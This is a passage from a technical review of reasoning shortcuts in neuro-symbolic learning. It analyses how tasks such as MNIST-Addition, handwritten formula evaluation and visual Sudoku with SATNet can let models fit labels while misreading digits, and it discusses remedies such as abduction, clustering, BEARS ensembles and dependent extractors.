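| True rule | Results for 0,0 / 0,1 / 1,1 | Results needed after the exchange |
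|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 (XNOR) |
| AND | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 (OR) |
| Addition | 0 / 1 / 10 | 01 / 0 / 1 |

For example, the network would read 11 + 1 = 100 as 00 + 0 = 011. In the last column, 0 + 0 gives 01, so the program writes 1 and carries 0. In the next column, 0 and the carried 0 again give 01. The result is 011, which matches the right side of the equation.

The exchange of 0 and 1 depends on the program accepting 01 as a result, and Dai and colleagues list 01 among the possibilities. A ban on leading zeros would rule out the exchange for addition, because 1 + 1 = 10 would become 0 + 0 = 01. The ban wouldn't suit XOR, where correct equations such as 11 XOR 10 = 01 can have a leading zero. Giving the program the addition rule would also rule out the exchange, since 0 + 0 = 0 would become 1 + 1 = 1, which is false.

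The operators don't have this problem. There are 24 ways to assign the network's four outputs to the four symbols, but only two of these assignments turn the images of 1 + 1 = 10 into a well-formed equation. Both assign + and = correctly, and they differ only in which digit is 0.

Dai and colleagues combine these 24 assignments with 64 possible sets of rules, giving a search space of 1,536 possibilities. Their main text doesn't discuss the exchange, and their method cannot rule it out, because it maximises consistency with the labels and both solutions are equally consistent. In the version with arbitrary characters this is harmless, since neither character is really a 0. The exchange also doesn't count as a joint reasoning shortcut, because it only renames the digits. But in the version with ordinary digits, a network could misread every digit and still judge every equation correctly, though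 one annotated digit would be enough to identify the right solution.

Transferring the network to another task may not reveal exchanged digits either. Dai and colleagues reused the network trained on addition for XOR equations, and it learned the new task faster than an untrained one. But the program had to learn the XOR rule from scratch, so a network with exchanged digits could have done just as well by learning XNOR.

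They also tested a puzzle with a fixed rule. The input was a chessboard on which MNIST images stood for pieces (6 for a castle, 8 for a bishop and 9 for a queen), and the label was whether the position was valid. Three versions of abductive learning got between 97.6% and 98.1% of the boards right, compared with 73.6% for a convolutional network. These pieces are harder to confuse than 0 and 1 because they attack along different lines, which the program specifies.

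### When the label is a number

In handwritten formula evaluation, the model receives a formula such as 2 + 3 × 4, labelled with its value, 14. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning*, built a data set of 10,000 training and 2,000 test formulas from images of the ten digits and the operators +, −, × and ÷. The images came from a handwriting competition, not from MNIST. The arithmetic and the grammar of formulas are built into the model, but it has to learn to recognize all 14 symbols.

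Their method, back-search, is a form of abduction that works down from the answer. Suppose the network reads 2 + 3 × 5, which is 17, but the correct answer is 14. The product would have to be 12, so the 5 would have to be a 4. No other single change works. The 2, for example, would have to become −1, which isn't a digit. The network therefore trains on 2 + 3 × 4.

Other corrections are ambiguous. If the images show 4 + 2 and the network reads 4 + 3, changing one symbol can produce either 4 + 2 or 3 + 3, and both give the right value of 6. The search gives priority to the change whose new symbol is most probable relative to the old one. Li and colleagues call a correction spurious if it gives the right value but the wrong formula, and they describe avoiding such corrections as an open problem.

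A formula's exact value still narrows down its possible readings far more than a true-or-false label does. A formula with two digits and one operator has 390 possible readings, leaving out division by zero. If all are equally likely, knowing the exact value leaves about 12 on average. A true-or-false label divides the readings into only two groups, so it leaves at least 195 on average. Of the possible values, 44 can come from only one such formula, including 81 = 9 × 9, −9 = 0 − 9 and 5/7 = 5 ÷ 7. Together these formulas determine all ten digits, so a shared classifier trained on every formula of this kind has no shortcut.

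The experiments fit this analysis. The table gives the percentage of formulas evaluated correctly, followed by the percentage of symbols read correctly. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, learns only from readings that happen to give the right value. MAPO also stores those readings for reuse.

| Method | A quarter of the training data | All the training data |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 3.5 / 17.0 | 3.4 / 17.0 |
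| MAPO | 5.1 / 31.6 | 71.7 / 96.7 |
| MAPO, network pretrained on annotated symbols | 68.7 / 96.2 | 95.6 / 99.1 |
| Back-search | 93.3 / 98.8 | 98.5 / 99.7 |

Symbol accuracy is higher than formula accuracy throughout, whereas a shortcut usually produces the reverse. If errors were independent, reading 99.7% of symbols correctly would give the right value for about 98.5% of five-symbol formulas. Training was hardest at the start, because random readings of a formula almost never give the right value.

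Li and colleagues also applied back-search to questions about pictures of simple objects, where the model has to work out which program answers the question. Longer searches helped little on this task. The researchers suggest that spurious corrections are more common here because many different programs produce the same answer, such as "yes".

### Knowledge complexity

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, proposed a measure of how much a rule and its labels reveal. Their knowledge complexity is the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out:

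$$D_{KB} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{z} \mathbf{1}\{\, z \text{ is inconsistent with the label } y \,\}\Big]$$

If there are *C* combinations in total, an average of *C* − *D<sub>KB</sub>* remain. For the sum of two digits, *C* is 100, and an average of 6.7 pairs remain if all pairs are equally common.

Yang and colleagues proved that if more than one combination remains on average, and the extractor can learn any mapping, the concept error can be unbounded while the label error is zero. They measure concept error as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the true combination. A joint extractor that reads (3,5) as (4,4) with certainty gives the sum 8 a probability of 1, so its label error is 0. It gives the true pair a probability of 0, so its concept error is infinite. The theorem doesn't cover a shared classifier, which can't learn every mapping.

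The measure is calculated for each label separately, so it does not capture what a model can learn from the same digit in different pairs. In the worked example with (4,5) and (2,3), the two sums allow ten and six readings, respectively, an average of 8. Adding (5,5) and (5,3), which allow nine readings each, raises the average to 8.5. Knowledge complexity therefore falls slightly, even though the extra pairs remove all 59 shortcuts for a shared classifier.

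Yang and colleagues also set an upper limit on what they call shortcut risk, the concept error minus the training error. On average it is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(C - D_{KB}) + \gamma,$$

where *γ* depends on how far label smoothing or pretraining restricts the network's predictions. A second version adds terms for the size of the training set. To test the theory, they built six versions of MNIST-Addition, from level I, where an average of 7.40 pairs remain, to level VI, where 8.80 do. That difference raises the limit by less than 0.09, far too little to explain how much the models' accuracy fell.

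### Whether abduction reduces the risk

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* cites this work as proof that abductive learning reduces shortcut risk when it selects revisions well. According to one of the theorems, the risk is lower even if the program picks at random among the readings that fit the label, but this follows largely from the definition of shortcut risk as concept error minus training error. Suppose a network divides its probability equally among the nine pairs that add up to 8, which gives a concept error of ln 9, or about 2.2. Its training error is 0 under probabilistic logic, which adds up the nine probabilities, but 2.2 under random abduction, which scores one pair at a time. The same network therefore has a shortcut risk of 2.2 under probabilistic logic and 0 under random abduction.

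Another theorem is that the risk approaches zero as the program's chance of selecting a wrong reading approaches zero. This is true, but it assumes that the model has already learned most of what it has to learn.

The experiments are better evidence. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of digits read correctly, then the percentage of sums, averaged over five runs. The last four rows are versions of abductive learning that differ in how they choose among the readings that fit.

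| Method | Level I | Level VI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 22.9 / 66.2 | 2.8 / 25.4 |
| Semantic loss | 33.8 / 78.5 | 8.9 / 39.4 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 39.1 / 64.8 | 7.2 / 31.0 |
| Random choice | 82.2 / 79.5 | 31.6 / 25.2 |
| Fewest changes | 80.6 / 79.1 | 19.5 / 12.2 |
| Network's own confidence | 89.6 / 83.2 | 4.0 / 33.2 |
| Confidence of a pretrained network | 98.6 / 97.3 | 98.6 / 97.2 |

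Abductive learning did much better than the other methods at level I, though the results of random choice varied by 32 percentage points between runs. Random choice may help because it keeps the network from settling on an early guess. The true digit is also always among the candidates, while a wrong digit fits only some of the sums that contain an image of the true one.

Among the methods without pretraining, using the network's own confidence worked best at level I. At level VI it nearly always gave wrong digits, because the labels provided less correction and the network trained on its own mistakes. The pretrained network in the last row recognised only 38% of MNIST digits, but its guidance was enough to reach 98.6%. Because that version had information about the digits that the others lacked, its lead can't be credited to abduction alone.

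The choice of revision matters less when the labels leave little doubt. *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2023) simplified the equation task to three handwritten Boolean symbols. Choosing a revision at random, by probability or by the number of changes gave an accuracy above 98% each time, as did averaging over all the candidates. For harder tasks, *Curriculum Abductive Learning for Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2025) starts training with simple examples and moves on to complex ones, presumably to make the network's early guesses more reliable.

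### How a wrong reading becomes permanent

In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) studied which of several possible readings training converges on. Their version of abductive learning weights every reading that fits the label by its current probability, rather than choosing a single revision, and this gives the same updates as the exact semantic loss. The difference between abductive and probabilistic methods therefore comes from how a system selects readings, not from abduction itself.

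A wrong reading can provably become permanent in a model with fixed image features and yes-or-no concepts, if any two complete readings that fit the labels differ in at least two places. Once the model gives more than a 50% probability to satisfying all the labels together, further training of the same kind can't change any concept it has assigned. To change one, the model would have to pass through a point where both values were equally likely, and the probability of satisfying all the labels there is at most 50%.

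Their experiments used photographs of cats and birds in groups of four, each group labelled with its number of cats. In one experiment, there were 9,216 ways to classify the 24 photographs that matched the counts. All 96 models fitted the counts, but 93 of them misidentified at least one animal. In another, they trained whole networks on 1,024 photographs, using two optimisers, SGD and Adam, from the same starting points. In all 28 cases where both networks fitted the counts, they classified some photographs differently, with a median of 90 disagreements.

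In *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, He and Li (2025) proved that when several readings fit the labels, the expected concept error depends on how much those readings disagree. But Gao and Jiang showed that training can go wrong even when only one reading fits.

When a shared classifier is trained on sums of zeros and ones, it has to read the digits correctly to fit (0,0) with the sum 0 and (1,1) with the sum 2. Suppose it reads each digit backwards with a probability of 0.9. For the pair (0,1), whose sum is 1, the backwards reading has a probability of 0.81 and the correct one 0.01. The backwards reading gets 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%, of the credit, so training on this pair makes the error worse. Pairs of equal digits have a much stronger effect in the opposite direction, because the backwards reading doesn't match their sums and gets no credit. If each digit occurs about ten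 times as often beside the other digit as beside its own kind, the two effects balance and the network stays at 90% backwards, even though it gets the equal pairs wrong.

Gao and Jiang found this behaviour in trained models, again with cats and birds. When mixed pairs made up 90% of the training objective, all 96 runs identified every animal correctly. At 98%, 25 of the 96 runs got every animal in the training set wrong.

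## Sudoku grids made of digit images

Visual Sudoku replaces the printed digits of a Sudoku puzzle with MNIST images. In a solved grid, every row, column and 3-by-3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Researchers use two versions of the task. In completion, the model receives a partly filled grid and must fill in the blanks. In classification, it receives a full grid and must decide whether the grid is valid. Unlike classification labels, completion labels name digits, so they can determine what the images show.

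### SATNet

Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) reported a system that learned to complete visual Sudoku grids without being given the rules. The system uses SATNet, a neural-network layer that approximately solves MAXSAT problems. The aim in a MAXSAT problem is to set true-or-false variables so that they satisfy as many clauses in a list as possible. A Sudoku grid needs 729 variables, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 81 cells. A programmer would normally write clauses such as "cells 1 and 2 don't both contain a 5". SATNet instead learns its clauses, as a matrix of weights *S*, from pairs of unsolved and solved grids.

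Gradient-based training needs quantities that can change gradually, which true-or-false variables can't. SATNet therefore replaces each variable with a vector *v<sub>i</sub>* of length 1. The angle between this vector and a fixed "truth direction" gives the probability that the variable is true. If *V* is the matrix of all these vectors, the layer solves

$$\text{minimise } \langle S^\top S,\, V^\top V \rangle \quad \text{subject to } \lVert v_i \rVert = 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

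It keeps the vectors for the given cells fixed and adjusts the others one at a time until they stop changing. Training can pass corrections back through this calculation to adjust both the clauses and a network that supplies the digits. In visual Sudoku, that network is convolutional and reads each image separately.

Wang and colleagues trained on 9,000 grids and tested on 1,000, with an average of 36.2 given digits per grid. The table shows the percentage of test grids each model completed correctly.

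| Model | Digits given as symbols | Digits given as images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.04 | 0 |
| Convolutional network with the blank cells marked | 15.1 | 0.1 |
| SATNet | 98.3 | 63.2 |

SATNet also solved 98.3% of the symbolic grids after a fixed shuffle of the variables, so it didn't depend on the layout. Wang and colleagues compared its 63.2% on the image grids with a "theoretical best" of about 75%. That figure is 0.992<sup>36.2</sup>, the chance that a network with 99.2% digit accuracy reads every given digit correctly.

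### The label leak

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, examined the published code and found that training had revealed the digits in the images. The label for each puzzle was the whole solved grid, including the cells that the model received as images. The training loss compared all 729 output variables with this label:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{given cells}} \mathrm{BCE}(z_i, l_i) \;+ \sum_{o \,\in\, \text{blank cells}} \mathrm{BCE}(z_o, l_o)$$

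Here *z* is an output, *l* is its correct value, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the correct value falls.

The first sum is harmless when the input digits are symbols, because SATNet copies the given cells to its output unchanged. They always match the label, so the sum is zero. When the input digits are images, SATNet copies the convolutional network's predictions, and the first sum compares each prediction with the true digit. This is ordinary supervised training of a digit classifier. With 9,000 grids and 36.2 given digits per grid, the sum supplies about 326,000 digit labels, more than four times the number of images in MNIST.

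Chang and colleagues removed the leak by masking the given cells, so that only the blank cells counted towards the loss. They ran each version from ten random starting points. The table shows the average percentage of test grids solved.

| Cells that count towards the loss | Digits given as symbols | Digits given as images |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 97.6 | 11.9 |
| Blank cells only | 97.6 | 0.0 |

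Without the leaked labels, the convolutional network never recognised digits better than chance. In the two successful runs with the labels, the network first learned to recognise digits while the share of solved grids stayed at zero. SATNet learned to complete the grids only after that.

The other eight runs failed despite the leak, which is why the average is 11.9%, far below the original 63.2%. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, traced this instability to a bug in the gradient code and to how the loss on the given cells reached the digit network. After they corrected both, SATNet solved 66.5% of grids with the leak but still none without it.

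### Why SATNet failed without the leak

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list this work among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts. But by their own definition, SATNet's failure wasn't a shortcut, because the masked version solved none of the training grids.

The labels for the blank cells also determine which digit each image shows, at least if the model knows the rules. Suppose a shared classifier reads every 3 as a 7. Whenever an image of a 3 is in the same row as a blank cell that should contain a 7, a solver that follows the rules can't put a 7 there, so it gets that cell wrong. The same argument applies to all 72 ways of mistaking one digit for another, and a few ordinary grids should be enough to rule them all out.

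SATNet had to learn the rules as well as the digits, and learning each depended on the other. Random readings of the given cells contain no pattern from which to learn the rules, and while the rules are still random, errors in the blank cells provide no useful information for correcting the readings. Training therefore had no starting point, even though a correct solution existed.

Chang and colleagues also devised a much easier test, the MNIST mapping problem. A network turns one digit image into ten variables, and SATNet has to learn which of ten output variables goes with each. A good digit classifier gets about 99% right, but SATNet's accuracy depended heavily on its settings. When the digit network and SATNet both had a learning rate of 0.001, nine of ten runs failed and average accuracy was 19.9%. Making the digit network's learning rate 100 times lower raised the average to 96.3%,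 and changes to that network's optimiser and output layer raised it to 99.1%. An ordinary network without SATNet averaged 72.1%.

A high score on this test shows that the network can distinguish the ten digits, but not that the intermediate variables represent the intended digits, because SATNet can learn a different matching for each of the 10! possible orders. None of the models Chang and colleagues tested could solve visual Sudoku without the leak.

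### Clustering the images first

Topan and colleagues prevented the leak by deleting the labels of the given cells from the data set. They call this version ungrounded and the original grounded. Their remedy separates two tasks that SATNet had to learn together, telling the digit images apart and matching them to the right digits.

Topan and colleagues first sorted the images into nine groups with InfoGAN, an image-generating network that can discover categories without labels. In successful runs, about 95.6% of images ended up in the group that matched their digit. The researchers then trained a smaller network to predict an image's group. This network could assign an image to group 4, for example, but nothing yet connected that group to a particular digit.

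The next step found the connection while SATNet was learning the rules. SATNet filled in the blank cells with group numbers, and a special loss compared them with the correct digits:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, \max_{j}\, \exp\!\big[-\mathrm{BCE}(y(j),\, \hat{y}(i))\big]$$

The list *ŷ*(*i*) contains the predicted probability that each cell belongs to group *i*, and the list *y*(*j*) marks the cells labelled *j*. The exponential is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 for a poor one, so the loss is lowest when every group matches some digit. In practice, Topan and colleagues replaced the maximum with a smoother function.

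SATNet filled in only 22.3% of cells correctly during this step, about twice the chance rate, but that was enough to match each group to its digit. Topan and colleagues then fixed the matching and trained the whole system with the ordinary loss. A final correction layer raised the share of solved grids from 62.8% to 64.8%.

| System | Labels for given cells | Grids solved | Given digits read correctly |
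|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | Yes | 66.5% | 99.0% |
| SATNet | No | 0% | 11.6% |
| SATNet with clustering | No | 64.8% | 98.9% |

After training on the puzzles, digit accuracy was above the 95.6% that InfoGAN's clustering had achieved, so the training corrected many of the images that InfoGAN had put in the wrong group.

The clustering step adds no digit labels, but it does add the information that there are nine kinds of image and that images of the same kind look alike. This leaves 9! = 362,880 ways to match groups with digits, and the labels of the blank cells determine which is correct. The method needs a clustering accuracy of at least about 88%, and four of ten InfoGAN runs fell below that. It also relies on the digits being the most obvious visual categories in MNIST. If the images mixed handwritten and printed digits, the clusters might separate the two styles instead.

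### When the solver corrects the reader

Topan and colleagues pointed out that a solver could sometimes repair a misread digit, because the misreading can produce a contradiction, such as two fives in the same row. The "theoretical best" of 75% assumes that one misread digit always ruins a grid. SATNet itself could seldom make such repairs. When the researchers changed one given digit in symbolic puzzles, SATNet solved at most 3.2% of them.

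In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) trained one network to read the images and another to predict which pairs of values can't occur together in two cells. During training, the system filled in the missing labels of the given cells with its own predictions. It started with grids that had only 17 given digits, because these have the fewest missing labels, and added fuller grids later. At test time, an exact solver completed the grids and could override the digit network's readings.

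The digit network read 98.8% of MNIST digits correctly. The solver completed 69.3% to 72.9% of grids when it had to accept every reading, and 92.1% to 93.4% when it could overrule them. An earlier system read 99.6% to 99.7% of digits correctly and solved 92.2% to 94.4% of grids. The share of solved grids is therefore a poor measure of how well a model reads digits, since a good solver can compensate for a less accurate digit network.

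Defresne and colleagues write that none of the methods had labels for the given cells, but they title the results table "Grounded Visual Sudoku", their term for the version with the leak. This makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### Classification and the renaming symmetry

The classification task usually uses a 4-by-4 grid containing four different digits. *NeuPSL* (2022), which credits the task to Augustine and colleagues, labels a grid as correct if no digit repeats in any row, column or 2-by-2 block.

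Whether a digit repeats depends only on which cells contain the same digit, not on which digit it is. If someone changes every 1 to a 2, every 2 to a 3, every 3 to a 4 and every 4 to a 1, a valid grid stays valid and an invalid one stays invalid. For any such renaming *σ*,

$$\mathrm{valid}(\sigma(g)) = \mathrm{valid}(g) \quad \text{for every grid } g.$$

A shared classifier can therefore use any of the 4! = 24 renamings and still get every label right. A 9-by-9 grid has 9! = 362,880 renamings. Mathematicians use the same symmetry when they count Sudoku grids. *Counting, Symmetries and Equivalence Classes of Sudoku Grids* (2026), for example, treats two arrangements as equivalent if relabelling the digits turns one into the other.

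More grids can't remove these alternatives, because the equation holds for every possible grid, valid or invalid. A single valid grid is enough to reduce the 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 possible mappings to the 24 renamings. Each of its rows contains all four digits, so a classifier that gave two of them the same value would produce a repeat and label the grid invalid. In MNIST-EvenOdd, by contrast, one well-chosen extra pair removes all 35 shortcuts.

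A more detailed label doesn't help either if renaming the digits leaves it unchanged. *A-NeSI* (2022) and *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) represent the label as a list with one entry for each pair of cells that must differ, which makes 56 entries for a 4-by-4 grid. Even if a training set supplied all 56, renaming the digits wouldn't change any of them.

Tests on new grids can't detect a classifier that consistently swaps digit labels, because it gets those grids right too. It would also pass the looser of the two standards for symbol grounding that Bembenek and Murray describe, which accepts any workable mapping that generalises.

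### Digit accuracy with and without annotated images

In September 2026, Galván-López and colleagues tested the four systems from their MNIST-EvenOdd experiment on classifying 4-by-4 Sudoku grids as valid or invalid, again giving two of the systems one annotated image per digit. They trained the systems on 300 grids, half of them valid, and tested them on 1,000.

The last column of the table gives the expected grid accuracy of a model that reads each digit correctly with probability *q* and makes independent errors. Such a model reads all 16 cells of a valid grid correctly with probability *q*<sup>16</sup>. It will almost always classify an invalid grid as invalid, even if it misreads some digits. Since half the grids are valid, its accuracy should be about (1 + *q*<sup>16</sup>)/2.

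| System | Annotated images per digit | Digits right | Grids right | Grids expected from digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with one candidate | 0 | 31.8% ± 16.0 | 75.8% ± 9.7 | 50.0% |
| Search with several candidates | 0 | 27.1% ± 20.3 | 74.5% ± 9.5 | 50.0% |
| Prototypes with semantic loss | 1 | 98.8% ± 0.3 | 91.2% ± 2.3 | 91.2% |
| Soft-PNet | 1 | 98.6% ± 0.6 | 89.8% ± 4.0 | 89.9% |

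The calculation matches the results of the two systems with annotated images almost exactly. The other two classified far more grids correctly than their digit accuracy would allow. Galván-López and colleagues conclude that these models relied on "structural pattern matching rather than digit recognition". But they also attribute the failure to ambiguity over the permutation of the digits, which alone could explain the numbers. To get 75.8% of grids right, a model would have to read about 96% of digits consistently, though it could give them the wrong names. A random renaming of four digits leaves one unchanged on average, which gives a digit accuracy of 25%, close to the 27% and 32% in the table. The large variation between runs is also consistent with this explanation, because a perfectly consistent model with renamed digits would score 0%, 25% or 50%, depending on how many digits kept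 their names.

If this explanation is right, renaming would remove most of the models' errors. Annotated images of three digits would be enough to find the right names, since the fourth digit would get the remaining name. A 9-by-9 grid would need annotated images of eight digits.

### Tracing how digit identities reach the model

Bembenek and Murray show that for some rules, including those in Sudoku classification, no training method can guarantee that a model learns the intended symbols from the final labels alone, however much data it uses. Their result assumes that the model receives no other information about the true symbols, so it does not cover models first trained on annotated symbols. If a model reliably reads the digits correctly in Sudoku classification, something other than the validity labels must have identified them. One should therefore trace every path by which digit identities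 could reach the training signal before crediting any model with symbol grounding.

SATNet received the digit identities because its loss was missing a mask. Other researchers provide the identities openly because they are studying something else. *FF-NSL* (2021) learns the rules of a valid grid from the readings of networks already trained on the digits. *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving* (2020) supplies the rules of Sudoku and a large set of labelled digits, and studies how to combine a classifier with a solver. Both are reasonable tests of reasoning with imperfect readings, but neither tests symbol grounding.

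The true digits can also influence the result through the choice of which models to report, even if they never enter the loss. If ten researchers each train several classifiers on valid and invalid grids and keep the ones with the best digit accuracy, some will have the right names by luck, since a random assignment of names to four digits is correct one time in 24.

Because of this symmetry, a system that learns 4-by-4 grids only from validity labels should average about 25% digit accuracy over many runs, so a much higher average points to a leak. In one of their control experiments, Galván-López and colleagues stopped Soft-PNet from using the annotated images to score candidate grids, but its digit accuracy was still 90.0%, with a standard deviation of only 3.7 points over ten runs. Validity labels can't produce that result, so the digit identities probably came from another part of the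 training objective, which uses the same annotated images to keep the digits apart. A control that removed those images completely would show what the model can learn from the grids alone.

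## Sums that fix some digits and leave others open

MNIST-Half is a version of MNIST-Addition with only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums in the training data:

$$0 + 0 = 0, \qquad 0 + 1 = 1, \qquad 2 + 3 = 5, \qquad 2 + 4 = 6.$$

These sums determine the values of 0 and 1 but leave 2, 3 and 4 open. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) introduced the puzzle in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* to test whether a model is less confident in its readings of the open digits.

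### Solving the four sums

The pair (0,0) forces a shared classifier to read 0 as 0, and (0,1) then forces it to read 1 as 1. If it reads 2 as *t*, it has to read 3 as 5 − *t* and 4 as 6 − *t*. No value can exceed 4, so *t* has to be 2, 3 or 4.

| *t* | Values assigned to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|
| 2 (intended) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 4, 1, 2 |

With ten output values instead of five, *t* could be anything from 0 to 5, and six mappings would fit.

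A model using either shortcut misclassifies all three open digits. If every ordered pair is equally common, 0 and 1 make up six of every 14 digits, so the model classifies 42.9% of the digits correctly. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all scored about 43%.

Both shortcuts also give two digits the same value, so maximising entropy would favour the intended mapping. MNIST-Half shows how models behave without entropy maximisation.

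### Awareness of shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues call a model aware of its reasoning shortcuts if it predicts the labels accurately, gives high confidence to concepts that the data determine and gives low confidence to concepts that shortcuts affect. An even blend of the three mappings would meet this standard on MNIST-Half:

| Image | Value 0 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
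| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In their main text, Marconato and colleagues describe 0 as the only unaffected digit, but their appendix lists both 0 and 1. The table shows how both can be true. Images of 0 and 1 each have only one possible value, but only the value 0 always stands for the same digit, since the value 1 could also come from an image of a 3.

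Awareness doesn't reveal the values of the open digits, but it shows which digits to annotate. The three mappings all disagree on the value of a 2, a 3 or a 4, so annotating one image of any of these digits leaves only the intended mapping. Annotating a 0 or 1 rules out nothing, and a training digit picked at random has a 43% chance of being a 0 or 1.

To measure how well confidence matches accuracy, researchers use the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence and calculate

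$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \, \big| \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \big|,$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *n* predictions are in group *b*, and acc<sub>b</sub> and conf<sub>b</sub> are the group's accuracy and average confidence. On the training sums, the three systems had errors of 0.69 to 0.71 for digits but only 0.01 to 0.02 for sums. A model's confidence in the sum therefore gives no warning of a shortcut.

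The digit errors are higher than this formula should give. A model that is completely certain of every reading and right 43% of the time would have an error of 0.57, so the published calculation probably differs in some way. The figures are still useful for comparing methods.

### BEARS

BEARS trains a group of models, called an ensemble, and averages their predictions. If the models learn different mappings, the average is uncertain where the mappings disagree and confident where they agree.

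Training adds one member at a time. Member number *t* maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x) \;+\; \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C \mid x) \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Big) \;+\; \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(C \mid x)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct labels, and the second rewards readings that differ from the ensemble's average. The second term is 0 if the second member reads an image exactly as the first does, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if both are certain but disagree. The last term rewards uncertainty within a single member, but it made little difference on the digit puzzles, so Marconato and colleagues set its weight to zero there. The weight *γ*<sub>1</sub> needs careful tuning because the members learn the same shortcut if it is too low, and differ but fit the labels poorly if it is too high.

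The table gives the calibration error for digits, first on the training sums and then on unseen ones. Each ensemble had five members. The members of the ordinary ensemble were also trained to differ, but without using the rule.

| System | Alone | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
| Semantic loss | 0.71 / 0.88 | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.38 / 0.37 |
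| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.36 / 0.32 |

BEARS roughly halved the error, while ordinary ensembles barely reduced it on the training sums. BEARS needs more training time, which grows with the number of ensemble members. DeepProbLog's calibration error for the training sums also rose, from 0.02 to 0.09.

Marconato and colleagues tested whether BEARS helps choose which objects to annotate, but they used coloured shapes instead of digits. They started with ten annotated red squares and repeatedly requested the colour and shape of the ten objects with the most uncertain readings. With BEARS, DeepProbLog exceeded 90% concept accuracy after 50 requests. Without BEARS, it levelled off at around 75%, the same as with randomly chosen objects.

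### Why independence prevents awareness

Most neuro-symbolic systems assume that concepts are independent given the images. The probability of reading two images as (2,3) is then the probability of a 2 in the first image times the probability of a 3 in the second. This simplifies the calculations, but van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that the assumption biases networks towards overconfidence and prevents them from representing several valid options at once.

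In two-bit XOR, for example, swapping 0 and 1 is the only shortcut for a shared classifier. Given images of a 1 and a 0, a model aware of this shortcut would divide its probability equally between (1,0) and (0,1), so each image would have a 50% chance of being a 1. A model that gives the images the same chances but treats them as independent spreads its probability equally over all four pairs.

| Reading | XOR | Aware model | Independent model |
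|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| (0,1) | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| (1,0) | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0% | 25% |

The independent model gives the correct label a probability of only 50%. If it assigns probability *p* to the first image being a 1 and *q* to the second being a 1, the label 1 has probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. This equals 1 only when one of *p* and *q* is 1 and the other is 0, so a perfect fit requires certainty about both digits.

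Addition has the same problem. In MNIST-Half, (2,3), (3,2) and (4,1) all fit the sum 5. If a model predicts the two digits independently, its predictions can always have the correct sum only if it assigns each image a single digit with certainty. A model that gives some probability to both 2 and 3 for each image also gives some to (2,2) and (3,3), which have the wrong sums.

In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for yes-or-no concepts, an independent model can blend several mappings only if, for each true combination, the mappings' readings agree on some concepts and include every combination of values for the rest. A rule that copies the first bit and ignores the second meets this condition, but useful rules rarely do. In 20 runs on XOR, an independent model always learned the labels, but it swapped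 the digits in 11 runs.

### Dependence alone is not enough

The same researchers compared an independent extractor, a joint extractor with an output for each pair of bits, and an autoregressive extractor, which reads the first digit and uses that reading to help read the second. They trained each extractor with the ordinary objective, which raises the total probability of all readings that fit the label, and with another that trains the extractor to give each of those readings equal probability.

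They also used a puzzle called Traffic Lights, where the label is 0 only if both images show a 1. It has no shortcuts for a shared classifier, because pairs labeled 0 show which images are ones, and pairs of different digits then show which are zeros. The calibration errors are for digit predictions.

| Extractor | Objective | XOR: labels right | XOR: calibration error | Traffic Lights: digits right | Traffic Lights: calibration error |
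|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Ordinary | 99.8% | 0.55 | 99.9% | 0.002 |
| Independent | Equal | 51.5% | 0.29 | 46.3% | 0.30 |
| Joint | Ordinary | 99.7% | 0.45 | 69.3% | 0.30 |
| Joint | Equal | 99.7% | 0.07 | 75.7% | 0.01 |
| Autoregressive | Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.55 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
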